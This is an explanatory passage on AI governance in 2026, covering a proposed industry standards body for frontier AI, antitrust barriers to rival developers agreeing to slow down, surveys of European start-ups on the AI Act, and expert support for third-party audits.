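Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a joint standards body before Amodei's first essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. They based the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

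The companies first wanted federal oversight, but their second choice does not include it. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, which stalled after Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg publicly objected. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Basu sums up the administration's approach that month as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

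The body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The reported plans include no limit on speed or compute, and Stan notes that they do not specify any enforcement powers. By the test, a firm seeking protection would propose these same measures.

However, the founders would bear the burden first. According to 李, the companies do not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or most open-weight developers, though the body's capability benchmarks could later bring them in. Some people in the industry fear that the body will become a barrier to entry and that rivals, especially open-weight developers, will have little say in its standards. Certification could also hurt exempt developers if customers came to prefer certified models, as websites came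 to prefer Google after the GDPR.

Smaller developers have reason to care who writes the rules. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, asks that question in the title of *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* It does not reject all safety commitments, however. In November, Cohere and the French developer Mistral joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to Nichols (2026), *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Signing a declaration is much easier than obeying standards that a larger competitor helped to write, so a company can consistently support one and distrust the other.

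### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law is one reason AI developers ask for legislation instead of agreeing on limits among themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to hold back better products resembles a cartel limiting output.

Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, reasoning that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good and that only Congress can decide otherwise for an industry. AI developers who claimed that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

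On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

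The plaintiffs need to show an agreement, because competitors may lawfully behave alike if each decides for itself. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege more than parallel behaviour. The subscribers' best precedent may be *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), in which a cinema manager sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all of them as recipients. The distributors accepted its main demands, and the Court allowed the inference that they had agreed. Amodei also made an open proposal to his rivals, and several endorsed it. But OpenAI had slowed its work a month before the essay and gave its own safety reasons, which makes an agreement harder to infer.

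Companies may jointly ask for a law even when it would be illegal for them to agree to the same rules among themselves. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled in the *Noerr* case that railways had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning together for laws that hurt trucking firms. This protection covers selfish campaigns as well as public-spirited ones, so a joint request for regulation is weak evidence of the companies' motives.

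Standards bodies get less protection. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that holds electrical wiring, packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members to vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that *Noerr* did not shield them from antitrust liability. FINRA's predecessor won immunity from some antitrust claims in 1975 because a federal agency supervised it closely. The planned AI body would lack that supervision. It could probably write testing standards lawfully if its process were open and fair, but a joint limit on the pace of AI development would be far riskier. A waiver covering only safety talks would not necessarily permit such a limit.

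### Start-ups that said they might leave Europe

The best-known survey of smaller companies is the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), by Germany's appliedAI Initiative and several European AI associations. It covered 113 AI start-ups in the EU and 15 venture capital firms while the law was still a draft. Half of the start-ups expected the Act to slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16 per cent (about 18 companies) were considering stopping AI development or moving outside the EU. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 23 per cent.

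The sample was not random. Associations with a stake in the law recruited the start-ups, and start-ups worried about it had more reason to answer. Many may also have overestimated what the law would require. A third expected their products to count as high-risk, compared with the European Commission's estimate of 5 to 15 per cent. When appliedAI classified 106 AI systems in 2023, it put 18 per cent in the high-risk class and could not tell whether another 40 per cent belonged there.

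Later surveys have asked more often about innovation than about leaving. In 2024 Deloitte surveyed 500 German managers, and 52 per cent expected the Act to limit their ability to innovate, while 19 per cent expected it to help. Nearly half had not yet looked closely at how to comply, so many of the managers were making predictions about a law they did not know well.

The 2022 survey asked companies what they might do and did not check later whether they did it. Its most worried respondents have also had little to react to, because the duties on high-risk systems were not due to apply until August 2026, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

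Better-known companies have mostly stayed in the EU. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI would stop operating there if it could not comply with the AI Act, and two days later said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice in 2025. Mistral's chief executive joined a July 2025 letter asking for a two-year pause in the Act, but the company also signed the Code and kept its headquarters in Paris. Meta refused to sign and kept selling in Europe. The German developer Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the largest models in 2024, but its founder said that having a European language model was not enough of a business.

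Promises to slow down have a similar record. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training systems stronger than GPT-4. He founded xAI the same month, and the company released its first chatbot that November.

These cases suggest that established companies are less likely to leave than their threats imply. The cases are a poorer guide to start-ups, which can move more cheaply and attract little notice when they close. Threats to withhold a product are more credible, since Meta did keep some of its open-weight models from European users.

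### What experts say about audits and licences

*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) surveyed specialists from leading AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 51 who replied, out of 92 invited, 98 per cent agreed that companies building AGI should have third parties audit their models. On average, company staff agreed with the survey's proposals more than academics or civil society did. This could be because large developers find audits easy to bear, or because their staff know the risks better.

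In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer, Schreier and colleagues asked 76 experts to assess 27 safety measures. Outside audits before release were among the measures most often considered effective. The experts included specialists in fields such as critical infrastructure and biological weapons, so support for audits extends beyond people who work on AI safety.

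Licences have had much less attention. The 2023 survey covered what companies should do, so experts could agree with it without supporting a government licence. Neither survey had experts predict whether audits would slow the race, and a measure can catch dangerous models without changing how fast developers build the next one.
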